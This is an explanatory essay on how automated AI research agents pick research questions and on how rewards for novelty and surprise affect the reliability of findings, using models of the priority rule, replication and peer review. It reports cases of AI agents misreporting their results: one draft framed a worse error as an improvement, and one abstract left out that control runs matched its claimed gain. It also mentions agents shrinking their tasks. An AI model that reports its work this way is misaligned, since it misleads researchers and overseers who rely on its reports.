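# What research directions automated AI scientists should find interesting, and how novelty incentives distort them

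## How AI research agents choose what to study

A research agent, or automated AI scientist, is an AI system that chooses or refines a research question, runs the study and reports the result with little human help. Most consist of a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text and code) with access to a search engine for papers, a computer for running experiments and an editor for writing up the results. They work mainly in fields where experiments consist of running code, especially machine learning.

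*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) traces the idea of an automated scientist back to programs of the 1980s that rediscovered physical laws from data, and to Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Adam's builders had fixed its model of the organism, its assays and its range of possible hypotheses in advance, which left it little choice about what to study. When a system can study anything in a field, something in its design has to determine what it picks, whether that is a prompt, a score, a filter or a default that nobody thought about much.

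### From idea to report

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first system to cover the whole path from idea to finished paper. The system starts from a template, a small working program that trains a model and plots the results. The three templates cover diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise; a small language model trained on Shakespeare and two other standard text datasets; and "grokking", in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The system's language model reads the template, proposes a study that the code can support, and searches the literature for earlier versions of the idea. A coding assistant then edits the program, runs up to five experiments and keeps notes, which the system uses to write a paper section by section. A separate language-model reviewer scores the draft by the guidelines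 of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Each paper cost about $10 to $15.

Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take these papers at face value. One draft presented a rise in an error measure, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement".

By late 2026 much of the scaffolding had become unnecessary. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an off-the-shelf coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, an instruction document of about 7,300 words and no template. The agent writes down the three most obvious questions and then at least twelve more. It checks whether the new technology is incidental to each question, whether the answer follows from the definitions, and whether public data exist to test it, and discards the questions that fail. It looks up prior work on the best five, tries out the best three on a small scale, and sends all five to a different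 model for criticism. It then picks one, records a plan, runs the study on a laptop and writes the paper, with the whole process limited to twelve working hours. A reviewer from another company's model family reruns the analysis, and the agent gets two hours to revise. Fujimura reported five consecutive runs, including a pilot that was added to the count after some later results were in. All five produced a finished paper without research advice from a person, and outside AI reviewers mostly placed the papers at or near workshop level, the easier tier of conference publication.

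### Where the direction gets set

The person who writes the brief makes the first choice, and it may matter most. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura repeatedly rewrote the sentences that set the research area. With no area specified, the agent studied a version of the birthday problem from probability theory and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. With "computer science" as the field, it studied caches and document retrieval. In one such run, 7 of the 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication. These matched the constraints that the instructions had placed on the run itself, so the agent seems to have drawn its topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura then removed the field and added one sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned societal problems. Other parts of the instructions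 changed in the same version, so the added sentence may not fully explain the shift.

The briefs given to AI research agents differ a good deal in how much they let the agents decide. Pfister (2026) presents ScientistTwo as fully autonomous, but a human expert supplies the problem and the system forms only the hypotheses. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, and told them to make progress and not stop.

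In their idea prompt, Lu and colleagues cast their model as "an ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". They showed it its earlier ideas and asked for the next "impactful and creative" one, with its own ratings for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt's opening line thus brings in the academic incentive to publish. Publication is a novelty reward, meaning anything that rewards newness. Fujimura tried to steer the agent away from obvious topics by capping the non-obviousness score of its first three candidates, and by having it start from recent technologies and look for uses outside computer science. Even so, one set of satellite data products came up in all five runs and featured in four of the chosen studies, although no run had access to another. Fujimura attributes part of this repetition to the procedure, because few recent technologies have both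 public outputs and public data to check them against.

The novelty check is a filter against repeating earlier work. In the AI Scientist, the model could query a database of papers up to ten times, reading ten abstracts per query, and was to call an idea novel if it found no paper with significant overlap. This filter was lenient. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the best papers, passed 146 of its own 154 ideas across the three templates. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited seven existing checks on 380 disguised published papers, which a check should reject, and 400 machine-generated ideas that human researchers later realised at least in part, which it should pass. The checks that caught the most disguised papers also tended to reject the most ideas that were later realised. The paper's own check, which compares a proposal with earlier work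 claim by claim, caught 97% of the disguised papers and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the later-realised ideas. However, language models disguised the papers and labelled the ideas, and each test searched a prepared pool of at most a few hundred papers, so performance on the open literature could well be worse.

Agents must then rank the ideas that survive, which takes research taste, the skill of judging which questions or proposals are worth pursuing before results are in. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogued 139 public code repositories for automated research, some of them benchmarks or libraries, and found that 85 compare candidates by a single number. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well agents rank. It gave six models seven new papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time, and rank each set. A separate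 agent then attempted every experiment. Compared with random picks, the agents' first choices more often matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first.

A ranking also settles how much to gamble. Exploration is effort spent on directions whose payoff is uncertain, as opposed to pushing further on something that already works. *Pro² Agent* (2026) gives a compact rule for it. Each hypothesis has the priority

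b / (N + 1)

where b is the agent's belief score for the hypothesis and N is the number of times it has already attacked the same problem. Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis a belief score of 0.8 but has tried that problem three times. Its priority is 0.2, and a hypothesis with a score of only 0.3 on an untouched problem goes ahead of it. The rule spreads effort over the problems on the agent's list. It does nothing to improve the list.

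The last decision is whether to continue or stop. Lu and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by capping each idea at five experiments, but in longer runs agents can persist too long or change direction too soon. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark, has agents write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, along lines that the original scientists proposed. It attributes the agents' failures to lenient checking, too little backtracking and a habit of shrinking the task, and longer runs did not reliably produce better papers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a shared environment for many agents, whose designers worried about "premature pivots". They added a supervisor agent whose only job is to hold the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 "ticks", and which may not suggest topics. *When Scientific Cognition Is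 No Longer Scarce* (2026) traces the difficulty of stopping to how easily AI generates ideas. One system kept finding new connections over as many as 2,000 rounds, but by then it was linking concepts it already had, and nothing in the process indicated when to stop.

### Whether a result holds up

Reliability is the chance that a reported finding is true and survives checking. Reproduction, the less demanding check, means getting the same numbers from the same data and analysis. Replication means testing the claim again with new data or a fresh run. Human science has a mediocre record on both. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large projects that replicated 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. They also cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

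Reproducing a result takes almost no effort when a research agent keeps good records, but it can be misleading, because the main claim can be wrong even when every number is reproducible. In the last of Fujimura's five runs, the agent asked whether satellite "embeddings", numerical summaries that an AI model computes from images of the ground, help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. The reviewer reran the analysis and regenerated the paper byte for byte. It also noticed that the agent's planned controls, which included shuffled embeddings, had produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. The draft's abstract had reported the gain without mentioning this. After the review, the agent revised its main result to say that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

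### Odd questions and startling answers

The wetland study also shows that "novel" can mean two things. Topic novelty is how unusual a study's question or combination of ideas is compared with earlier work, and result surprise is how unlikely the finding seemed before the study was done. The wetland study had some topic novelty because its question was fairly odd. The AI reviewers gave it only 3 out of 5 for novelty, but none of the five papers scored higher. It had almost no result surprise, since few people would have confidently expected the embeddings to help, and they added nothing demonstrable.

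The opposite case is a familiar question with a startling answer, such as whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, can break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put a million-dollar prize on this question. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that some quantity in the solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. (The problem usually refers to the version without such a force.) Anyone following Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work on breakdowns in fluids under rougher forces had less reason to be surprised.

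An agent can estimate how novel a topic is by searching the literature before it runs any experiments, but it can only guess how surprising the result will be. The AI Scientist's prompt had a single rating for novelty, whereas Fujimura's procedure scores "novelty" and "unpredictability" separately. Even with separate scores, the AI reviewers judged the main answer partly predictable from the design in 19 of 20 external reviews.

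A reward for unusual topics changes which questions researchers ask, while a reward for surprising results takes effect after the data exist, when a researcher or agent can still choose which analysis to put in the abstract.

### The puzzle

Research on human science seems to disagree about whether novelty is rewarded too little or far too much. One body of work holds that funders and journals pass over unusual projects, so researchers learn to choose safer ones. Another holds that journals compete for striking findings that later fail to replicate. The first suggests building research agents to ask stranger questions, and the second suggests having them spend more time checking results, but both uses draw on the same computing budget. Both literatures could be right if science penalises unusual topics but rewards surprising results. Grant records, citation counts and replication studies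 can be used to test that explanation.

Asking agents for novelty often does not produce it. Lu and colleagues reported very similar ideas across different runs, and even across different models. In Kanke's experiment, where the instructions called for novel research, only 5% of the proposals that ran opened a new direction, and 44% of all proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether working alone or in teams. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026), who worked on the original AI Scientist, still sees a "limited ideation radius" in fully autonomous agents. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the research that human communities went on to publish, and reports that the proposals that depart from human work tend to be weaker.

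Some evidence suggests that AI agents may be no less original than human researchers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 comparison in which AI proposals scored higher on novelty than human ones, though the AI side sampled extensively and each human contributed only one idea. *TasteVal* (2026) sorts experiments on its research tasks by how much of each is new. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered a published component. None contained a component that was absent from the literature. If expert work normally looks like this, an agent that mostly recombines known components is behaving like an ordinary researcher, and its lack of originality is not in itself a reason to push it further.

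## Models of novelty rewards, risk and checking

### Credit for being first

In human science, the priority rule already pulls researchers away from crowded directions by giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton described the rule in 1957, and *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) breaks its modern form into parts. The first team gets the reward, and a team that makes the same discovery a month later gets little or nothing. The reward is mainly prestige, which comes as prizes, promotion or a disease named after its discoverer. Scientists establish that they were first by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal.

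Some philosophers of science defend this seemingly harsh treatment of equally good work because it spreads people over projects. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, described the problem that arises when several research programmes pursue the same goal, such as a vaccine, and one looks more promising than the rest. If every scientist cares only about the truth, they all join the promising programme and nobody works on the others, which sometimes turn out to be right.

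Some invented numbers show the conflict. Ten scientists working on approach A would have a 60% chance of success. If two of them moved to approach B, the eight left on A would have a 55% chance and the two on B a 20% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works would then be 1 − 0.45 × 0.8, or 64%. The community gains from the split even though B is much less likely to succeed. In Romero's summary, Kitcher's answer is that scientists also want credit, which the members of a successful programme share. Each of ten people on A can expect 6% of the credit for a discovery, while each of two people on B can expect 10%, which gives people a reason to move to B that they wouldn't have if they cared only about the truth.

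Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, went further and argued that the priority rule allocates scientists across research programmes in roughly the right way for society. Romero explains the reasoning by comparing the rule with a scheme that rewards every programme according to its expected usefulness. Scientists would spread out under either scheme, but the priority rule sends more of them to the programmes with the best prospects, because coming second brings no reward. Strevens thinks this is right, since a second discovery of the same thing gives society nothing new.

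An online essay, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, argues that scientists don't need the push, because curious people would explore a neglected theory anyway if it offered more left to discover. That may be true of people, but it is harder to believe of research agents built on similar models. In Kanke's experiment, four models wrote down the same follow-up first. But an operator who runs a thousand agents can assign 200 of them to work on approach B. Prestige also has no effect on an agent unless someone imitates it in a prompt or a training score, so the case for applying the priority rule to agents is weaker than the case for applying it to people.

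Romero's objection is more serious. The first discovery brings society the whole benefit only if the finding is true, and under the priority rule scientists get credit before anyone knows whether it is. Referees can check whether a study's design looks sound, which gives some reason to expect that it would replicate, but they do not rerun the experiment.

His main example is a set of nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, with more than 1,000 participants, that a leading social psychology journal published in 2011. In one design, people took a memory test and then practised some of the words. They had done better on the words they later practised, which looked like evidence for extrasensory perception. The work met the field's ordinary standards. When three laboratories reran it and found no effect, the same journal rejected their paper because the journal did not publish direct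 replications. A second journal rejected the paper for the same reason.

According to Romero, the case shows how the incentives ordinarily work. A successful replication earns little credit because it is not new. A failed one should earn more because it proves somebody wrong, but standard statistics make it hard to argue from "we found no effect" to "there is no effect", and editors treat such papers as inconclusive. Direct replications made up less than 1% of published work in the social sciences. Romero concedes that the defence of the priority rule suits the historical cases Merton had in mind, in physics and mathematics; a correct proof, for instance, does not need a second sample of participants.

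### Publishable and true

Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe the same conflict from their own experience in *Scientific Utopia*. Nosek and Motyl had 1,979 people match the shade of grey in which a word appeared. Political moderates did so more accurately than people on the far left or right, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred tries. The result seemed to show that extremists literally see the world in black and white. They had a journal in mind, and Motyl was about to enter the job market.

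They then reran the study on 1,300 new people, enough to give a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and found no significant effect (p = 0.59). They admit that they might have published only the first result if their lab mates had not known about the rerun. They also say they reran the study partly because their laboratory could collect data online at almost no cost.

Research agents often share that advantage, but they have no lab mates. If nobody reads an agent's logs, its paper can leave out a failed rerun without embarrassing anyone.

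Nosek and colleagues list ordinary choices that raise the chance of a publishable result and are sometimes sensible: measuring several outcomes, stopping data collection when an effect appears, treating a failed study as a pilot. They do not think fraud is the main problem. Any of these choices can lead to selective reporting, which means publishing the analyses that gave a wanted result and leaving out the rest. A researcher who wants a result finds the analysis that produces it more reasonable than the others, and may do so sincerely. Editors add to the pressure. In a 1990 survey that the paper cites, 94% of editors agreed that their journals' policies did not list replications among the work they encouraged. When editors reject a replication because "we already knew that", Nosek and colleagues make the good point that usually somebody had only claimed the result.

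### How often a surprising finding is true

Part of the damage from rewarding surprise follows from arithmetic. The positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are true, depends on power (the chance that a study detects an effect that exists), the false positive rate (the chance that it reports an effect that does not exist), and the prior probability, or prior (the chance, before any test, that the hypothesis is true).

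positive predictive value = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior))

The statistician John Ioannidis used this reasoning in 2005 to argue that more than half of published findings are false. *The world of research has gone berserk* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) notes that other researchers dispute how far the conclusion goes. The table applies the formula, which is not in dispute, to 1,000 hypotheses, with a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

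| Case | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.5 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Prior of 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Prior of 0.05, positives replicated independently | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Prior of 0.05, checker shares the fault behind half of the false positives | 32 | 24.9 | 56% |

The studies in the second row have the same power and statistical standard as those in the first, and neither row involves selective reporting. Most of the second row's positives are false because 950 of its hypotheses were false and only 50 were true. Testing them would be expected to yield about 48 false positives (5% of 950) and 40 true ones (80% of 50).

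The same result is easier to see in odds. A positive finding multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the ratio of power to the false positive rate, which is 16 here. Even odds become 16 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 16 to 19. Any hypothesis with a prior probability below 1 in 17 is still more likely false than true after a positive result.

Selective reporting raises the effective false positive rate. At a rate of 0.2, the multiplier drops from 16 to 4, and the share of positive results that are true falls from 94% to 80% for the even bets but from 46% to 17% for the long shots. Flexible analysis therefore reduces the reliability of positive results most when the hypothesis is surprising, which is also when a positive result is rewarded most.

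The formula includes the prior but nothing about the topic. A question can be new and still have an even chance of a positive answer, whereas a positive result is surprising when its prior was low. So rewarding surprising results lowers the positive predictive value directly, while rewarding novel topics lowers it only to the extent that hypotheses on unfamiliar topics are less likely to be true. They may well be, since there is less earlier evidence to guide the choice of hypothesis, but how much less likely is an empirical question.

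None of this makes long shots a mistake. The even bets yield 400 true findings and the long shots 40, so a programme of long shots pays if each true finding is worth more than ten times as much. If every positive also gets one independent replication out of the same budget, the break-even point falls to about 7.6 times, because the safe programme has far more positives to check. (This ignores the harm that false findings do before anyone catches them.)

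### How strongly journals favour surprise

Campbell and Gustafson model researchers who choose their priors with publication in mind. A researcher has a fixed budget and decides how much power to give each study and how likely a hypothesis to test. In one version, journals publish a positive result with the probability

(1 − prior)^m

where m stands for how strongly they prefer surprise, and they publish no negative results. With m at zero, journals ignore surprise and researchers do best by testing things that are almost certainly true. As m rises, safe hypotheses become unpublishable and researchers move to riskier ones.

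How far they move depends on m. With power fixed at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.05, the prior that produces the most papers per study is about 0.47 when m is 1, 0.2 when m is 3, and 0.04 when m is 9. At those priors, 93%, 80% and 40% of findings are true. A mild preference for surprise therefore does almost no harm, and it keeps people from testing the obvious. The literature becomes mostly false only when the preference is very lopsided. At m = 9, journals would publish 69% of the positives at a prior of 0.04 and only 0.2% of those at even odds. Real journals are probably not that extreme. But a prompt or a training score can be as extreme as its author likes, and a developer who doubles the weight on "surprising" may leave the harmless range without noticing.

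Researchers in the model also choose their studies' statistical power, and their incentives are poor even when journals have no preference for surprising results. Campbell and Gustafson consider a field in which 10% of hypotheses are true and journals publish every positive result. Raising power from 55% to 85% more than doubles the sample each study needs, but raises the chance of publication only from 10% to 13%. A researcher who wants more papers therefore does better to run many small studies, even though the higher power would raise the share of published findings that are true from 55% to about 65%.

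### Checks that share a fault

In the table, replication appears to make findings much more reliable for little extra work. Only positive results need it, so the long-shot programme runs 87.5 more studies on top of 1,000, and the share of its findings that are true rises from 46% to 93%. The programme also loses 8 of its 40 true findings, because a rerun with a power of 0.8 misses one real effect in five.

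The benefit of checking depends on the rerun being independent. Romero points out that if the original team and the replicators use instruments with the same miscalibration, a false finding will replicate. Suppose that half of the 47.5 false positives came from a fault that the checker shares. Those 23.75 all pass the rerun, and 5% of the other half, about 1.2, pass by chance. The checker then confirms 32 true findings and 24.9 false ones, so 56% of the confirmed findings are true, only a little more than without any check.

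A second rerun by the same checker rejects another fifth of the true findings but none of those with the shared fault, so the share of remaining findings that are true falls to 52%. Someone counting successful replications would believe that the findings had become more secure.

Research agents are unusually exposed to this problem. Two agents may use the same language model, software library and dataset, without the differences in equipment, habits and training that arise unplanned between human laboratories. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that several AI reviewers sharing a model or training data should not count as independent confirmation. Fujimura used a reviewer from another company's model family, which removes one common source of faults, but the reviewer still worked with the original data. The assumption that half of the false positives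 share a fault is only for illustration. Nobody knows the real figure for research agents, and it probably varies a great deal between fields.

### Checking before or after publication

Even independent replication takes resources, and replicating every positive result may be wasteful. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, simulated a scientific community under two policies. Under the private policy, investigators try to replicate every significant result and publish only those that replicate. Under the public policy, they publish every significant result immediately, and the community tries to replicate only those it finds interesting.

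Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulate a grid of 100 possible experiments, about 9% of which would find a real effect. The simulated community runs 100 studies, usually with a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The simulation decides which findings are interesting by giving each one a citation count drawn at random from a curve fitted to 1,665 real psychology articles. A finding with a count above the 90th percentile, about 23 citations, has a good chance of attracting a replication. They ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times.

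Both policies found the same number of true and interesting effects, but the private policy needed about ten more experiments, or roughly 10% of the community's effort. The gap widened when a theory guided the search. When true effects were clustered together and a perfect theory identified the cluster, the private policy needed nearly 40% more experiments, because more of the first studies succeeded and each success required a rerun. When convincing null results also counted as findings, the gap reached 50% or more. Lewandowsky and Oberauer explain that much of what scientists find is of little interest to other scientists, and replicating it wastes effort.

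The advantage remained with a lower power of 0.5, with a false positive rate of 0.2 to imitate selective reporting, and with no true effects at all, which they suggest is the situation in parapsychology. It disappears only if every finding is equally interesting, because the two policies are then the same.

The simulation assigns interest at random, so a false finding is as likely to attract attention as a true one. This limits what the simulation can show about novelty. Lewandowsky and Oberauer defend the assumption with evidence that citations do not predict replicability. If surprise attracts interest, though, the most interesting findings will also have the lowest prior probability of being true. The public policy would still direct checks to where they are most needed, but the errors would have had the most attention before anyone caught them.

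The other limit is that findings nobody checks may still do harm. With these inputs, the first round yields an average of 11.75 positives, of which 4.55 are false, and most of the false ones stay in the literature. They do little harm if people ignore them, as assumed in the simulation, but a research agent that searches by keyword can pick up a paper that no human has ever cared about.

The comparison also depends on how much work experiments take. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimate that the public policy adds 188 hours of editing and reviewing, or 16 hours for each of the 11.75 papers, and consider this less work than ten more psychology experiments. By that count, the public policy stops saving effort once a replication takes less than about 19 hours. Fujimura's agent ran a whole study, including the writing, within a limit of twelve hours on a laptop. If agents run the experiments and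 people still review the papers, checking results before publication may well take less effort than the public policy.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer want unchecked findings to be published only provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citation and press coverage. Successful replicators would become co-authors, and a failed replication would lead to a public withdrawal. They worry, reasonably, that a published claim keeps its influence even after a retraction.

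### Should journals publish unlikely results?

*Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) centres on that worry. It is a written debate among psychologists that started from reports that honeybees can do arithmetic. Richard Shiffrin argues for leniency. He reads the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence as a standard for accepting a claim after a long series of tests, not for publishing it for the first time. He argues that a strict standard at the outset would produce a literature that confirms what people already believe. He would accept many false leads for a few important discoveries, and thinks the false leads do little damage because other scientists ignore most of them.

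E.-J. Wagenmakers replies that regularly publishing false claims "pollutes the literature and erodes trust". Journals generally want strong claims, so a tentative report of something odd becomes a confident one before it is published. Once enough of these accumulate, researchers can no longer tell which are worth following up. His example is behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues can change what people do minutes or even months later. He thinks the whole subfield spent decades mistaking noise for signal.

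The two disagree mostly about how well scientists can sort findings after publication. Shiffrin trusts scientists' judgement, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer's public policy also depends on it. Joachim Vandekerckhove, another participant, doubts the evidence for that trust. A paper without published follow-ups may have been ignored, or several laboratories may have failed to replicate it and left their results unpublished. He proposes registering studies publicly before data collection, so that readers can see both what worked and what did not. This seems the strongest contribution to the debate, because it does not require anyone to guess which results are too unlikely to publish. It is also easy to apply to research agents, because their operators can record every run automatically.

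Result surprise also depends on who is judging. Shiffrin, who does not study animal cognition, thought the claim that bees can do arithmetic unlikely. Jonathon Crystal listed earlier experiments in which bees had counted, categorised and judged whether things were the same or different, which make arithmetic look less remarkable. An agent that scores its own findings for surprise therefore needs the right specialist's expectations to score them well.

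### When reviewers respond too

Unlike the models above, which treat reviewers' behaviour as fixed, Liu and colleagues' model is a game in which both authors and reviewers choose strategies. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check, such as polish or a familiar structure. Humans and AI systems can use any of these strategies.

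Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews done by proxy. The advantage to an author of acceptance-oriented over exploratory research is

α + βy

and the advantage to a reviewer of proxy over careful assessment is

γ + κx

When all reviewing is careful, y is zero and the author's advantage is α, which combines what authors save by doing easier research with the difference in the chance of acceptance. β measures how much the advantage grows as proxy reviewing spreads. For reviewers, when all authors explore, γ is the time saved by a quick review minus the value they place on getting it right. κ measures how much more attractive the quick review becomes as acceptance-oriented papers grow more common. In each group, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads.

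If α = γ = −1 and β = κ = 2, authors are indifferent when y is 0.5 and reviewers when x is 0.5, so the threshold point is (0.5, 0.5). If 40% of authors chase acceptance and 30% of reviews are done by proxy at the start, the advantage of chasing acceptance is −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4 and that of reviewing by proxy is −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2. Both are negative, so both practices shrink, which makes the advantages more negative, and the community moves towards exploration and careful review. If the shares start at 60% and 70% instead, the advantages are +0.4 and +0.2, and both practices grow until they are universal.

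There are two stable outcomes because each group's best choice depends on what the other group is doing. An author who explores while everyone reviews by proxy gets rejected, and a reviewer who reads carefully while authors flood the system with papers loses free time. Both outcomes are stable if α and γ are negative while α + β and γ + κ are positive. From a mixed start, such as x = 70% of authors flooding and y = 40% of reviews done by proxy, the two shares first move in opposite directions. If both groups adjust at the same speed, this example ends with flooding and proxy review whenever x + y is greater than 1, and here it is 1.1.

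Liu and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and have not estimated them from any real conference. In their baseline the threshold is (0.5, 0.25), so authors start to switch when only a quarter of reviews are by proxy. The acceptance rate is 65% in both stable outcomes. The scientific value of accepted work per submission is 0.65 in the good outcome and 0.39 in the bad one, a loss of 40% that a count of publications would not reveal. But the loss follows from their assumption that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, everyone in the model would behave the same way, but the "bad" outcome would be the better one.

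A less visible assumption, that careful reviewers favor exploratory papers, matters more for the choice of research directions. If exploration takes more resources than acceptance-oriented work, α can be negative only when careful reviewers accept exploratory papers more often than acceptance-oriented ones. In the baseline, they accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others. Yet Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. If careful reviewers also mark down unusual work, α is positive, the good outcome is no longer stable, and better reviewing will not restore it.

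Faster production can have the same effect. Suppose acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time an explorer needs for one. Even under careful review, they earn 2 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.70 in the baseline's units, while an explorer earns 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. Acceptance-oriented work then does better however reviewers behave. This result is the most relevant to research agents, whose output can grow by far more than a factor of two.

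The game also suggests ways out. An institution can pay for careful audits of a fixed share of submissions, which in the baseline must exceed 75% to guarantee recovery from any mixed starting point. It can also reward careful reviewers, and this reward need not be permanent. From a start of 80% acceptance-oriented authors and 80% proxy reviews, a large enough reward that lasted 43 units of model time shifted the community far enough for the good practices to sustain each other after the money stopped. (A unit of model time corresponds to nothing on a calendar.)

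### When AI makes distant questions pay

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans (2025) asks how AI changes the questions that human scientists choose. He builds on a model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider in which questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. A decision-maker estimates the answer to an unstudied question from the nearest known answers and acts only if the uncertainty is below a limit, q. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve these decisions.

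Novelty here is the distance d between a new question and the nearest one with a known answer. For a discovery beyond the edge of current knowledge, the benefit is

d − d²/(6q)

for distances up to 3q. The benefit rises with distance, but more and more slowly, because the stretch between the old knowledge and the new becomes too uncertain to use. It peaks at 3q. Distant research also costs more, so scientists settle somewhere between 2q and 3q, which is closer to existing knowledge than would be best for society.

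Gans then gives the decision-maker an AI that interpolates. It perfectly answers any question between two known points if they are no further apart than its range, and it is useless otherwise. For example, if the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg are known, an AI with a range of 40 mg can work out the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. A discovery within the AI's range of existing knowledge now brings the full benefit d, with nothing subtracted for uncertainty.

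As AI improves, it can make research less novel before making it more novel. If q is 1 and research costs almost nothing, scientists without AI go out to a distance of 3 and get a benefit of 1.5. An AI with a range of 1 would give them a benefit of only 1, so they ignore it. An AI with a range of 2 would give them a benefit of 2, so they use it and pull back from 3 to 2. They go further than they would have gone alone only when the AI's range exceeds 3, and then they go exactly as far as it can reach. If research costs are above a critical level, AI never reduces novelty.

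AI therefore raises the incentive for novel work only if its range exceeds both the distance scientists would have chosen without it and the point at which using it becomes worthwhile. In Gans's treatment, the incentive also depends on the gaps left within existing knowledge. One discovery in the middle of a gap 1.8 times the AI's range lets the AI cover both halves, for a benefit of 1.8 ranges, while a discovery beyond the edge of knowledge brings a benefit of at most one range with the AI's help. The middle of a gap is also easier to research. As long as such gaps remain, a capable AI makes filling them more attractive than pushing outwards.

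The reward in this model depends on where a question lies, not on its answer, so it rewards only topic novelty. It rewards that novelty for its usefulness to later decisions, which journals and citation counts do not do. The model also assumes that only humans make discoveries, which the agents' proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has made outdated. Research in the model can fail only by finding nothing, never by publishing a wrong answer, so the model cannot show whether findings on more distant questions would hold up.

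## What publication and grant records show about risky topics

The models above assume a given reward for novelty. Publication and grant records can show how large that reward has been, at least for topic novelty. Most studies treat a novel topic as an unusual combination of familiar parts, because computers can search millions of papers for such combinations. The studies differ in which parts they count.

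### Four ways to measure a topic

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) measures novelty by the chemicals that papers discuss. It uses about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of biomedical papers, which are labelled with those chemicals. Two chemicals in the same paper form a link in a network, and a paper counts as novel if it adds a chemical or link that is new to the network.

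Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked at the journals in a paper's reference list. A paper scores only if it cites together two journals that no paper since 1980 had combined, and it scores more if the two journals are far apart:

novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

Similarity is close to 1 if other papers tend to cite the two journals alongside the same third journals, and close to 0 if they do not. One example is a 2004 paper on a machine that slices tissue and photographs each layer, which later helped researchers map the wiring of the brain. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, each joining a materials science journal to one in a field such as neuroscience or cell biology. The similarity within each new pair was almost 0, so each added nearly 1 to the paper's score. The total was 8.99, which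 put the paper in the top 1% of its field.

A study from Bordeaux, Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019), in *The Right Job and the Job Right*, used the keywords that authors choose for their own papers. For every pair of keywords in a field and year, it calculates

commonness = (all keyword pairs × articles using both) / (articles using the first × articles using the second)

Suppose a field has 100,000 keyword pairs in a year, and 1,000 articles use "wetlands", 200 use "embeddings" and one uses both. The pair's commonness is 0.5, meaning it appears half as often as expected by chance. A paper's novelty depends on roughly the rarest of its pairs.

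The fourth method uses a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, so the distance between two lists indicates how much the papers differ in topic. Hao, Xu and colleagues used these distances in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*) to measure the range of topics a group of papers covers.

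These measures often identify different papers as novel. Carayol and colleagues compared their keyword score with a score based on rare pairs of cited journals and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores can differ because a paper may ask a new question while citing the usual sources, or use sources from a distant field to study an old question.

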